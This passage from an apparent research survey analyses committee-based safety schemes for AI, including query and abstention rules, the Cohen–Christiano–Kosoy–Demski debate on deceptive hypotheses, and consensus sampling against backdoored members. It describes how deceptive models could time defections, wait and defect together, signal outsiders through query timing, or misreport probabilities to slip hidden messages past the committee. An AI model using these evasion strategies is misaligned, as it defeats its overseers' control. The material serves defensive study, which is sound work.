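The proof again follows the total weight. Let F be the share of weight behind the wrong answer and η the learning rate. Since e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, the logarithm of the total weight falls on average by at least ηF − η²F/(2q) in each round. The last term is larger than under full feedback because rare, heavily scaled losses vary more. Summing over the run and comparing with the best member, which makes m mistakes, gives for the committee's expected mistakes M

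M ≤ m + (ln N)/η + ηM/(2q)

Since M is at most T, the best choice of η makes the regret at most T√(2 ln N / c), where c = qT is the expected number of audits. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds for a fixed number of requests, so no method can avoid the extra regret from missing feedback in the worst case.

For ten members, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 audits, this allows a regret of 679. If the best member errs only 100 times, the inequality for M with η = 0.05 gives a much better limit of about 195 mistakes. The limit would be 124 if the committee saw the truth in every round, so auditing only a tenth of the rounds raises it by about 70.

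With about the same number of requests, the elementary rule guarantees at most 100 mistakes and usually makes far fewer if errors are independent. It asks for help when members disagree, while most random audits fall on rounds in which everyone is right. But random audits can expose shared errors. If all ten members err together in 50 of 10,000 rounds, 1,000 random audits find about five of these errors, and requests made only when members disagree find none. A committee that expects shared errors needs both kinds of request. The members must not be able to predict the audits. Otherwise, a deceptive member could defect only in rounds that nobody will check.

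Asking before answering is more valuable, since it also prevents a mistake. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) analyses this case. If the committee queries with probability q, its expected mistakes fall from M to (1 − q)M, and the inequality becomes

(1 − q)M ≤ m + (ln N)/η + M·(η/(2q) − q)

Setting η = 2q² removes the last term and leaves a regret of at most T² ln N/(2c²), where c is now the expected number of queries. In the published theorem, c is a strict limit on queries, and the regret bound is 2T² ln N/c² when c is large enough. For ten members and 10,000 rounds, the published bound is 461 with 1,000 queries and 115 with 2,000. Doubling the queries cuts the bound to a quarter, whereas doubling the audits lowers the general regret bound for audits by only about 30%.

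### Members that can also abstain

A model may recognise that an input is too hard for it. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) lets members abstain, and the committee learns the correct answer only when it abstains itself. The paper compares the committee with the member that abstains least often among those that never give a wrong answer. Such a member always exists because the pool includes one that always abstains, so the theorem needs no error budget.

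The counting argument behind the elementary rule fails when members can abstain. A member that always abstains disagrees with every answer, but no query ever shows it to be wrong. A committee that asked for help at every disagreement would therefore ask in every round. To be useful, it must sometimes answer when a remaining member abstains, which risks a mistake.

The algorithm by Gangrade and colleagues discards a member after its first observed mistake. If all remaining members give the same response, the committee gives it too. Otherwise, the committee queries with probability p and gives any answer proposed by a remaining member with probability 1 − p. Each time a remaining member is wrong, a query exposes it with probability p. Each member is therefore wrong at most 1/p times on average before the algorithm discards it, so the committee makes at most N/p expected mistakes. On average,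 the random queries add at most pT abstentions to those of the comparison member.

For ten members and a million rounds, p = 0.01 gives at most 1,000 expected mistakes and 10,000 extra abstentions. With p = 0.1, the limits are 100 and 100,000. Gangrade and colleagues also prove a limit on mistakes that holds with high probability against adaptive adversaries, but its constants are so large that at 99% confidence and p = 0.01, the limit is about 68,000.

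In general, the algorithm makes on the order of T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) excess abstentions, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve both rates. Setting μ = 1/2 makes both of order √T. Gangrade and colleagues note that in label-efficient prediction, where the comparison member may err but not abstain, the lowest rate both can share is T^(2/3).

The limit on mistakes holds even if every member that ever answers is unreliable, because the committee then falls back on the member that always abstains. But the committee can stop being useful. With p = 0.01, an honest member that errs in 1% of rounds lasts about 10,000 rounds before a query exposes one of its errors. If the pool contains ten such members with independent errors, all of them will be gone after about 29,000 rounds on average, and the committee will query in each of the remaining 971,000 rounds.

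*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) finds a similar trade-off when an adversary corrupts only some inputs. The rest come from an unknown distribution, and abstentions count as errors only on those. For any α between 0 and 1, an adversary that fixes its inputs in advance can force either mistakes of order T^α or needless abstentions of order T^(1−α) over T rounds. The paper's algorithm, AbstainBoost, does not reach this limit. For linear classifiers with d input features, its bounds are on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d^4.67·T^(1−α) needless abstentions, up to logarithmic factors. With ten features, d^4.67 is about 47,000, so at α = 1/4, where the two powers of T are equal, the abstention bound exceeds the number of rounds in a run of a million.

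Language models in public use often receive feedback only on the responses they give. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a system that uses scores for its own responses, for example whether an answer was wrong, to learn which abstention rule to follow. Unlike a system that asks for help first, it learns whether an answer was acceptable only after giving it. This is a reasonable way to improve a chatbot's factual answers, but it cannot protect against a first catastrophic answer.

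### Budgets for the size of errors

An error budget can also limit the size of each error. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, extend the "knows what it knows" framework to allow for approximation error, so no hypothesis has to represent the environment exactly. As Gangrade and colleagues describe the result, some hypothesis is always within a known distance Δ of the truth, and the learner's predictions end up within about 2Δ.

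An example with precise feedback shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose ten members estimate the probability that a code change will cause a failure, and one of them is always within Δ = 0.05 of the correct value. If the remaining members' estimates span more than 0.10, the committee queries. The truth cannot be within 0.05 of both the highest and the lowest estimate, so the query exposes at least one member whose error is too large, and the committee discards that member. This can happen at most nine times. If the estimates span 0.10 or less, the committee outputs the midpoint. The accurate member is within 0.05 of both the midpoint and the truth, so the committee's error is at most 0.10, or 2Δ.

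This example depends on a short list of members and exact feedback. Szita and Szepesvári found that allowing approximation errors can make learning much slower, even in simple problems. They also proved that an efficient learner that allows such errors still gives an efficient method for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act through reward.

A limit Δ on the size of errors suits members that are always slightly wrong, but not a member that is nearly always exact and on rare occasions disastrously wrong, because Δ has to cover its worst error. If a judgement can only be right or wrong, any useful limit amounts to assuming that the best member never errs.

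### Very large sets of members

The elementary rule needs a list of members short enough to count, since its limit on queries grows in proportion to N. For infinite classes of hypotheses, Zhang and Chaudhuri use the Littlestone dimension d, the number of mistakes that an adversary can force from the best deterministic learner when some hypothesis is always right. In some of these classes, a learner that abstains only a limited number of times must be allowed at least ℓ + d mistakes. Once it may make k ≥ ℓ + d mistakes, the number of rounds in which it errs or abstains is at most

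(k + 1)·e^((2k + 2)/(k + 1 − ℓ − d))

With ℓ = 5 and d = 10, the limit is about 10^15 for k = 15 and about 1,500 for k = 30. It is finite at the threshold but useful only well above it. The theorem does not help if even one mistake by the learner is unacceptable.

The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* proposes the same kind of rule for high-stakes AI systems. In its setup, 100 experts predict a human's answers. The system answers if all experts with good records give nearly the same probability, and otherwise asks the human. The main obstacle, according to the post, is scale, because such guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. The set of all models a training process might produce is far larger than either.

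## How many queries can deceptive members force by choosing when to defect?

When the members are all the hypotheses in a very large class, a query rule may require too many queries to be practical, even if one hypothesis is always right. Each deceptive hypothesis can force a query by defecting in a round when no others do, so the number of queries depends on how many deceptive hypotheses there are and when they defect.

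### An imitator that asks when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies the imitator from Cohen's post, which has to act as a human demonstrator would. The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. The environment never restarts, so mistakes can have permanent effects.

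In each round, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the total weight of all models ranked at or above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator queries the demonstrator, who then acts in its place.

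Suppose the demonstrator would take a harmful action with probability 1%, but a deceptive model with 99% of the weight predicts that action with certainty. The true model has the other 1%, and α is small enough for the imitator to keep both. An ordinary Bayesian mixture would take the harmful action about 99% of the time. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability either model gives it, which is 1% for the harmful action and zero for the safe one, and queries the demonstrator the remaining 99% of the time. Since the demonstrator may also take the harmful action when queried, the total probability of harm is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.99%. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, no deceptive model can more than double the probability of any action in a round. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an imitator of this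 kind to keep other AI systems close to human behaviour.

If the true model is in the class and has prior weight w, the imitator keeps it in every round with probability at least 1 − α/w. The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's weight, which starts at 1/w and never rises in expectation when the true model generates the data. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this inverse ever reaches 1/α, meaning that the weight has fallen to α, is at most α/w. For ten models with equal prior weights and α = 0.001, the imitator keeps the true model in every round with probability at least 99%.

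The guarantee on queries is much weaker. With A possible actions, the query probabilities θ₁, θ₂, … satisfy

expected value of (θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …) ≤ A·(24/w + 12)/α³

Queries may therefore continue forever, but at a rate that tends to zero. If this limit is L, the average rate over T rounds is at most the cube root of L/T. With ten models, two actions and α = 0.001, L is 504 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing in runs with fewer rounds than that. Since α has to be smaller than w, L grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

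Their simulation needed far fewer queries than the theorem's limit, which would be about 2 × 10^50 with equal prior weights. The imitator had 531,441 possible models of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 rounds, it made an average of 487 queries per run, and no client ever quit. But none of the wrong models chose its errors to cause trouble.

### A different dissenter each time

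In the discussion of Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano described a case in which deceptive hypotheses choose when to err. The case has N hypotheses, one of them true, and N potentially catastrophic decisions.

With N = 5 hypotheses, the deceptive members can force five queries. On one decision, all four deceptive hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the true one objects. On each of the other four decisions, a different deceptive hypothesis objects to the correct action and claims it would be catastrophic. On every decision, then, four hypotheses agree and one objects, and each hypothesis objects exactly once. The committee cannot tell which objection is honest, so it has to query on all five decisions.

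Cohen replied that the decisions are not perfectly alike, because each query can remove a hypothesis, but he accepted the conclusion. If the honest objection comes last, the committee needs four queries to remove the four deceptive hypotheses, which is the N − 1 worst case of the original query rule. If the honest objection is equally likely to fall on any decision and the committee skips a tenth of its queries at random, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10%.

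With equal prior weights, N is 1/w, so the number of queries is proportional to 1/w. The mistake bounds for weighted committees grow only with log(1/w), because each mistake removes at least a fixed share of the total weight. When one hypothesis out of N defects alone, the query removes only a tiny share. Christiano thought the prior weight of a correct model of a human was probably below 2^(−10^14). At that weight, log(1/w) would be about 10^14, while 1/w would have about 30 trillion digits.

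Cohen objected that most wrong hypotheses are not such close rivals. If the first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, he would expect at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth to have predicted something else. These would disappear at the logarithmic rate. The slow phase begins only when every remaining wrong hypothesis can predict correctly and errs on purpose. The relevant quantity is then the ratio of deceptive weight to true weight. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight w of 2^(−100) and the deceptive ones have 2^(−90) in total, the ratio is 1,024, although 1/w is 2^100.

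### Kosoy's margin rule

In the same discussion, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule for which the number of queries depends on this ratio. It covers questions with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that make definite predictions. The designers must know an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of the deceptive hypotheses and a lower limit δ on the prior weight of the true one. At the start, they discard every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ.

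In each round, let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. The committee answers 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε or if no remaining hypothesis predicts 1, and it answers 1 under the same rule with 0 and 1 swapped. Otherwise it queries and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. The deceptive hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, so an answer that leads by more than ε would also lead without them.

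To count the queries, let P be the total weight of the remaining hypotheses, measured by their priors. When the committee queries, the two sides differ by at most ε, so the side that turns out to be right has a weight of at most (P + ε)/2. The excess of P over ε therefore at least halves with each query. After log₂(1/ε) queries, rounded up, P is at most 2ε. Since every hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, no more than 2ε/δ of them remain. Each further query removes at least one, and the true hypothesis always stays, so

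queries ≤ log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ

If ε is 1% and δ is 0.1%, the committee makes at most 26 queries. The original query rule could need 999, because a thousand hypotheses may each have a prior weight of 0.1%.

The rule saves queries by sometimes overruling the true hypothesis. When honest but mistaken hypotheses lead by more than ε, the committee gives their wrong answer without asking. Kosoy assumes that predictions based only on non-deceptive hypotheses are safe, and says that this needs a formal justification. Kosoy also raises the difficulty that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis. The rule also assumes that replacing a safe answer with a query never makes the situation unsafe.

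Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a deterministic human. For a human who acts partly at random, he expected the number to grow with (ε/δ)², because deceptive hypotheses could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making plain errors. If ε/δ were 1,000, that would mean on the order of a million queries. He also worried about the computation needed to run so many hypotheses at once, and about many AI systems stopping to wait for help at the same time.

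### How large is the ratio?

Cohen thought it would be acceptable for the number of queries to grow in proportion to the ratio. His best guess was that the true model is simpler than its deceptive rivals, because a deceptive model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a short program can generate a longer one and run it, so part of a program can be longer than the whole. If models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective deceptive one. The ratio would then be about 2^100, or 1.3 × 10^30, and that many queries would take about 4 × 10^22 years at one query per second.

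*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives further reasons to expect few deceptive models. One hypothesis that worried Christiano is that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating the data and predict human behaviour well only to gain influence over our world. These beings would have to choose which world to imitate. Cohen and Hutter argue that a hypothesis that makes the same choice directly is simpler, because it doesn't have to describe the beings.

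Cohen and Hutter also argue that training should gradually remove a deceptive routine from a neural network. During training, the routine's only useful job is to approve the output of the part of the network that predicts human behaviour, and a fixed "yes" would do that equally well. Training should therefore put the routine's parameters to better use, just as a network that can classify both images and audio would lose its skill with audio if it were then trained only on images. They don't consider this argument conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture. They also limit their conclusion to systems that imitate humans, and consider long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning dangerous. Even if they are right about imitators, their argument doesn't give designers a value of ε to use in Kosoy's rule.

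### Would deceptive hypotheses spread out their defections?

The ratio limits the number of queries, but the number could be much lower if many hypotheses defect together, because a single query exposes all of them, however much weight they have. Cohen expected hypotheses to defect together often because some moments offer much better opportunities than others. Spreading out their defections would help deceptive hypotheses as a group by exhausting the human reviewers, but a hypothesis that defects early gains nothing from that. If 1% of the remaining deceptive hypotheses defected at each opportunity, about 6,900 queries would reduce 2^100 of them to one.

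Christiano doubted that competent deceptive hypotheses would choose the same moments to defect like this. He expected each to err with a probability below one over the number of rounds in any feasible training run. A popular moment is also a bad time to defect if the committee is likely to query then and a less popular moment is safer. Suppose the committee can make at most a billion queries and faces two billion competent deceptive hypotheses. Then at least one of the two billion best opportunities for harm has no more than a 50% chance of a query. A hypothesis that defects at that opportunity can expect to do at least half the harm available at the two-billionth-best one.

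Cohen replied that the committee queries in response to a defection rather than allocating its queries in advance, so a lone defection is as certain to trigger a query as one that many hypotheses join. Deceptive hypotheses could benefit from exhausting the reviewers only if the operators then quietly raised α, and none would have a reason to sacrifice itself for the others. This answers Christiano's argument if the committee can always make another query, but human reviewers have limited time, and his argument applies once that time runs out.

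If the ratio is 2^100, these incentives matter less than either side suggests. Specifying one round out of a billion takes about 30 bits, so a sufficiently rich class contains a billion versions of the same deceptive program, each written to defect in a different round. If the program is 100 bits shorter than the true model and specifying the round adds 30, each version still has 2^70 times the true model's weight. The committee would have to query in every round, even without a strategy for spreading out the defections. Cohen expected that hypotheses people can write down, but that would not arise naturally, would need much longer descriptions. The extra length could protect the committee, but only if it exceeds the remaining 70 bits.

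### Could they wait and defect together?

Evan Hubinger asked why deceptive hypotheses could not coordinate. Cohen answered that they never interact and act only once, and that any hypothesis could exploit the others' restraint by defecting first. Another commenter suggested that they might cooperate because their goals partly overlap, so each would rather see another deceptive model take control than have the operators end the experiment. Cohen thought few would have this preference, since a world shaped by one deceptive model would probably contain little that another values.

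Hubinger's most worrying case needs almost no coordination. Deceptive models with more prior weight than the true model could all imitate it perfectly until the committee stopped consulting it, then defect together without triggering a query. The bound on the true model's weight limits this risk, because the chance that the committee ever drops the true model is at most α/w, no matter how long the deceptive models wait to defect.

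This protection depends on a low α. One commenter imagined 10 billion equally weighted models, where all but one are deceptive and behave well until the human demonstrator is distracted, then kill him. With α = 10^(−4), the imitator keeps only 10,000 models, so it has probably dropped the true one and doesn't query. With α = 10^(−11), it keeps all 10 billion and queries in time because the true model disagrees with the rest. Setting α correctly requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues say they cannot offer general guidance on that.

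### When no hypothesis is always right

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski objects that having a true hypothesis in the class would not be enough. An honest hypothesis also has to stay among the few that the committee consults, which he considers unrealistic because "no realistic hypothesis has all the answers" and deceptive ones may sometimes make luckier guesses.

Demski later illustrated the problem with an example in which hypotheses imitate a woman named Sally. An honest hypothesis happens to predict her opinions about flowers well, while a deceptive one predicts her opinions about butter well. If butter becomes a major part of Sally's life, the honest hypothesis loses weight and may drop out before it can catch up. If only deceptive hypotheses remain, they can defect together.

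Cohen replied that there will still be a best realistic honest hypothesis, and the argument can apply to that one. Demski doubted that a single best one has to exist, since different hypotheses might keep overtaking each other.

Cohen's reply partly works. Suppose the true probability of everything observed so far is never more than K times the probability that some honest hypothesis gave it. The earlier proof shows that the committee drops this hypothesis with probability at most αK/w, where w is now the hypothesis's prior weight. But K can grow quickly. If Sally's actual answer had a true probability of 0.9 and the honest hypothesis gave it 0.01, that error multiplies K by 90. Five such errors multiply it by 5.9 billion, so α would have to be 5.9 billion times smaller to give the same protection. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses on the committee, which gives deceptive ones more chances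 to force queries.

When members give plain answers, an error budget plays the same role. To keep its best honest member through ℓ errors, the committee must also tolerate ℓ defections from each deceptive member, so each can force ℓ + 1 queries before the committee removes it. With one honest member, 1,024 deceptive ones and ℓ = 100, the earlier limit of N(ℓ + 1) − 1 is 103,524 queries, compared with 1,024 if the honest member never errs. Cohen's reply therefore preserves safety relative to the best honest member but requires many more queries.

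Tolerating defections also lets a deceptive member decide when the committee asks for help. Demski saw this as the most serious flaw in such rules. A self-driving car might request help during an emergency manoeuvre, or a deceptive member might use the timing of requests to send messages to the outside world. Cohen answered that an imitator would have copied the human's response to the emergency anyway, and that a member can time only one request before the committee discards it.

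With an error budget of 100, a deceptive member can force 101 queries. In a run of a million rounds, the timing of one query can convey about 20 bits of information, and the timing of 101 can convey about 1,480 bits, enough for 185 characters of text. Other members' queries would make such a message harder to read, but Cohen's argument that a member can convey little information no longer holds.

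### Ten trained models instead of a hypothesis class

A hypothesis class must be very large to plausibly contain a true model, so it can also contain an astronomical number of deceptive ones. In a committee of ten trained models with equal weights and at least one honest member, the ratio of deceptive to honest weight is at most nine to one. If the honest member never errs, nine deceptive members can force at most nine queries, even if they spread out their defections perfectly. If the honest member errs up to 100 times, they can force 909. Both numbers are manageable over a long run, so Christiano's example is a much smaller problem here than in a hypothesis class.

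But a committee of ten may have no honest member. Demski points out that if a training method produces a safe model only 10% of the time, a committee needs roughly ten models to have a good chance of including one. If the training runs were independent, ten models would have a 65% chance of including a safe one, and 22 would have a 90% chance. Demski thinks the runs are probably far from independent, because our uncertainty is mostly about whether the method itself produces safe models. If the method fails in every run, adding more models uses more compute without adding an honest member.

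## When are partly benign members enough?

A committee may not need a member that is safe on every input. If its members are unsafe on different inputs, enough of them may be safe on each input to constrain the others. Whether this works depends on how the members are partly benign.

### Three kinds of partly benign member

A member may have a small chance of causing harm on every input. Suppose each of three members inserts a security hole into one program in 1,000, whatever the task. A rule that requires agreement will filter the holes out if each member tends to insert a different one, but not if all three learned the same insecure habit from their training data, because then they will agree on the hole.

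Other members are safe only on some inputs, like the earlier reviewer that failed on one rarely used language. Its average risk may be tiny while its risk in that language is close to 100%, so asking it about the same input several times doesn't help. The committee needs other members that are safe on that input.

A member may also be safe until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase that an attacker planted during training or, for a deceptive member, a real opportunity to do harm. The Alignment Research Center, in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, expects that even a deceptive system that is very good at recognising tests would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. In testing, such a member could therefore look like one with a tiny chance of harm on every input. A trigger is especially dangerous for a committee if several members respond to it.

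### The coverage condition

A committee of N members has coverage if at least s of them are safe on each input, though the safe members can differ between inputs. A member is safe on an input if it is very unlikely to produce a harmful output on that input.

Suppose three members write code. One writes unsafe code in a rare programming language, another when handling payments, and the third when handling dates. Two members are then safe on any task that involves only one of these weaknesses. A payment system written in the rare language breaks the condition for s = 2, because it leaves only one safe member.

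Coverage depends on how the members' failures overlap, not only on how often each member fails. If each of three members is unsafe on 10% of inputs, their unsafe inputs may not overlap at all. If their failures are independent, at least two are unsafe on 2.8% of inputs, and if they always fail together, all three are unsafe on the same 10%. In the worst case for s = 2, coverage fails on 15% of inputs, which is more often than any single member fails. This happens when each member shares half of its unsafe inputs with one other member and the remaining half with the third.

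Developers can sometimes create coverage by choosing the training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, divide the data into separate parts and train one model on each. If a copyrighted work appears in only one part, only one model can memorise it. To illustrate, they added many copies of two pictures to a standard image collection, put each picture in a different part, and trained an image generator on each part. Each generator reproduced the picture in its own part but not the other. They then combined the generators in a way that protects both pictures.

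The same design could limit the effect of poisoned documents, as long as an attacker cannot get the same backdoor into more than N − s parts. It gives no protection if the training method itself tends to produce deceptive models.

### How consensus sampling works

In the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) presents a method that uses coverage without knowing which members are safe. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, developed it with the cryptographers Yael Tauman Kalai and Or Zamir. They wanted to guard against harms that nobody can reliably detect by inspecting an output, such as a subtle vulnerability in a program or a secret message hidden in an image (steganography).

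Consensus sampling compares the probabilities that the members give to an output, without judging whether the output is harmful. Kalai notes that humans cannot do this, because nobody can look at a picture of a cat and say how likely they were to draw exactly that cat. Comparing probabilities also detects agreement that comparing samples would miss. If two members each choose evenly among the same 1,000 good answers, their probabilities are identical, but they will pick the same answer only once in 1,000 attempts on average.

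For each prompt, the committee proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a member at random and draws an output from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the N members gives to this output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all N values.
3. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains.

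Suppose two safe members choose between harmless programs A and B, one with probabilities of 60% and 40% and the other with 40% and 60%. A deceptive member always writes program X, which contains a backdoor and which the safe members never write. With N = 3 and s = 2, the acceptance probabilities are:

| Output | Members' probabilities | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
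|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 60% |
| B | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 60% |
| X | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0% |

Each try produces A with probability 20%, B with probability 20%, and a rejection with probability 60%. The committee never outputs X, and with R = 5 tries it abstains 7.8% of the time.

When every member gives a single definite answer, the committee can accept an answer only if more than N − s members support it. With three members and s = 2, consensus sampling is then a majority vote that sometimes abstains. With s = 1 and R = 1, the probability that it outputs a given answer is the lowest probability any member assigns to that answer. Cohen and colleagues' imitator combines the models it keeps in the same way, but it queries the demonstrator where consensus sampling abstains.

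### The risk bound

Let a(y) be the average of the s smallest probabilities that members assign to an output y. In each try, the committee draws y with probability equal to the average over all members, then accepts it with probability a(y) divided by that average. The average over all members cancels, so the committee outputs y with probability a(y) in a single try.

No group of s members can have an average probability for y below a(y), because a(y) uses the s smallest values. Adding this up over all harmful outputs shows that the chance of harm in one try is at most the average risk of any s members, including the safest s. The committee makes at most R tries, so

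risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s members)

The other N − s members can behave in any way, and the bound holds whether or not the members' outputs overlap. A deceptive member cannot raise the chance of harm in a single try above the safe members' average. It can only withhold support from harmless outputs, which causes more rejections and so more tries.

To bound this influence, imagine that the committee draws R outputs from the safe members alone, and the unsafe members can either choose one of them or make the committee abstain. Some strategy for choosing gives exactly the same output probabilities as consensus sampling. The unsafe members therefore have no more influence on a response than they would by choosing among R + 1 options, which can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 4.4 bits for R = 20.

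The bound gives no real protection if s is larger than the true number of safe members. Suppose s = 2 but two of three members are deceptive and both always write X. The two smallest probabilities for X are then 0 and 1, so each try outputs X with probability 1/2. Only one member supports each harmless answer, so the committee never accepts one. Setting s = 1 would prevent this attack, but then any one of the three members could make the committee abstain every time by never supporting the others' outputs.

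### Overlap and abstention

The overlap between the safe members is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any of them gives to that output. Identical members have an overlap of 1, and members that never produce the same output have an overlap of 0. In the example with programs A and B, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

Let Z be the sum of a(y) over all outputs, which is the chance that a single try succeeds. The committee abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. With three members of which two are safe, the middle of the three probabilities is never below the smaller of the two safe ones. So a(y) is at least half of that smaller value, and Z is at least half the overlap. More generally, if s is more than half of N, then

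probability of abstaining ≤ (1 − overlap/s)^R

This formula can use the overlap among the N − s + 1 safe members that overlap most. Any group of this size includes at least one of the s members that assign the lowest probabilities to a given output, so the unsafe members cannot push all s of those probabilities below the group's minimum. If at least half of the members are unsafe, they can make the committee always abstain by assigning zero probability to every output the safe members might produce.

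For N = 3, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, each try succeeds with probability at least 0.1. The chance of abstaining after R tries is at most 0.9^R, or about 12% for R = 20. If the safe members have a one-in-a-million risk of harm on each prompt, the committee's risk is at most 20 in a million, or 20 expected harms over a million prompts.

Knowing the overlap tightens the risk bound. The committee makes a second try only if the first fails, which has probability at most 0.9, and a third only if the first two fail, which has probability at most 0.9². The factor of 20 therefore becomes 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹, or about 8.8, and it could not exceed 10 even with unlimited tries.

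A one-in-a-million risk may still be too high for a widely used system. To keep the total chance of harm over a million prompts below 1% with R = 20, the simple bound requires safe members with a risk of at most one in two billion per prompt. Testing cannot practically establish so low a rate. Kalai says the method is "not very useful" against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, if they succeed against today's models perhaps 5% of the time; a factor of ten would raise that rate to 50%.

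The guarantee is much stronger for harms that a safe member would produce only by a very unlikely accident. The chance that a safe member produces a particular 67-bit hidden message is about 1 in 10^20, so even 20 times that risk is negligible in practice. Kalai suggests that well-aligned models should also be extremely unlikely to write deliberately unsafe code. This is less certain, because a safe member can introduce a vulnerability by mistake, and other members may make the same mistake.

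No rule can guarantee a smaller risk multiplier than consensus sampling without abstaining more often. If a rule abstains no more often but has different output probabilities, it must give some output y a higher probability, relative to a(y), than consensus sampling does. That output might be harmful, and the s members least likely to produce it might be the only safe ones.

### Two small experiments

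Kalai and his co-authors first tested the method on strings of 64 binary digits, with N = 3 and s = 2. One safe source gave every string the same probability, and the other made each digit a 1 with probability 0.52. The unsafe source was random except at m secret positions, where it always wrote an m-bit message. Any string with this message in those positions counted as harmful. They tried messages of 1 to 16 bits and values of R from 1 to 5, with 20,000 trials for each combination.

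The committee suppressed longer messages more strongly and abstained less often as R grew, as the theory predicts. The 95% confidence intervals were barely visible in the plots. Under the acceptance rule, a committee with R = 5 should output a harmful string about 70% of the time for a one-bit message, because half of all random strings contain that message anyway. For a 16-bit message, it should do so about 1 time in 30,000, compared with 1 in 3 when a randomly picked member answers alone, and it should abstain about 6% of the time.

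The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available model that can generate images. For each of 30 short prompts, the unsafe source hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of these images, although they looked normal. The two safe sources were ordinary samples from the same Janus model. With N = 3 and s = 2, the results were:

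| Maximum tries, R | Abstained (95% interval) | Output a hidden number (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

Zero harmful outputs in 30 prompts is consistent with a true rate as high as 12%, so the evidence for a tiny risk comes from the proof. Kalai and his co-authors present the experiment as a sanity check with a deliberately simple adversary, which gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to every other. The two safe sources had the same distribution, so their overlap was perfect and the experiment did not test whether different models would overlap enough. In this setup, each try should in theory succeed half the time, giving abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, all within the measured intervals.

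### When the conditions fail

Overlap can shrink rapidly as outputs get longer. Suppose two safe members make independent, harmless choices between two wordings, and each picks a different favorite 60% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single choice, but only 4.4% for 100 choices and about 6 in a million for 500. If a third member gives neither wording any probability, keeping the abstention rate at 12% takes about 95 tries for 100 choices and about 670,000 for 500. For 500 choices and a one-in-a-million risk from each safe member, even the tighter bound allows a 28% chance of harm.

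This example exaggerates the problem if models adapt to what they have already written. A model that normally prefers one punctuation style may keep using another if the text began with it, so small differences in style need not keep accumulating. Still, Vyas and colleagues found little overlap in long texts even between language models trained by the same method.

Overlap is easier for short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. For longer outputs, the members could aim for a shared style. In one proposal, large models write brief hints for a smaller, more trusted model and check that the answer it produces is valid. This would give the outputs more in common, but the small model would have to be capable enough to use the hints.

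The committee must also know the members' true probabilities. Suppose a deceptive member draws an image with a hidden message but reports the probability that an ordinary model would give it. If the safe members give the image that same probability, the committee accepts it whenever the deceptive member draws it. The operators therefore have to run the members themselves and calculate each member's probabilities from the distribution it actually samples from. They can't do this with an outside company's model if the company doesn't provide access to the model's probabilities.

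Repeated use weakens the guarantee because risk and information leakage both add up. At 4.4 bits per response, 16 responses could in principle reveal the entire 67-bit credit card number. In longer tasks, outputs also affect later inputs, and extending the method to such interactions remains an open problem.

If most members fail on the same input, their agreement makes the committee more likely to accept the harmful output. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which looks for signs of unreliable consensus in panels of medical language models, reports that counter-evidence changed 14.0–26.5% of wrong consensuses and 3.3–5.5% of correct ones. A change in response to counter-evidence is therefore some evidence that the original consensus was wrong, but most wrong consensuses did not change.

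### Can the committee avoid abstaining?

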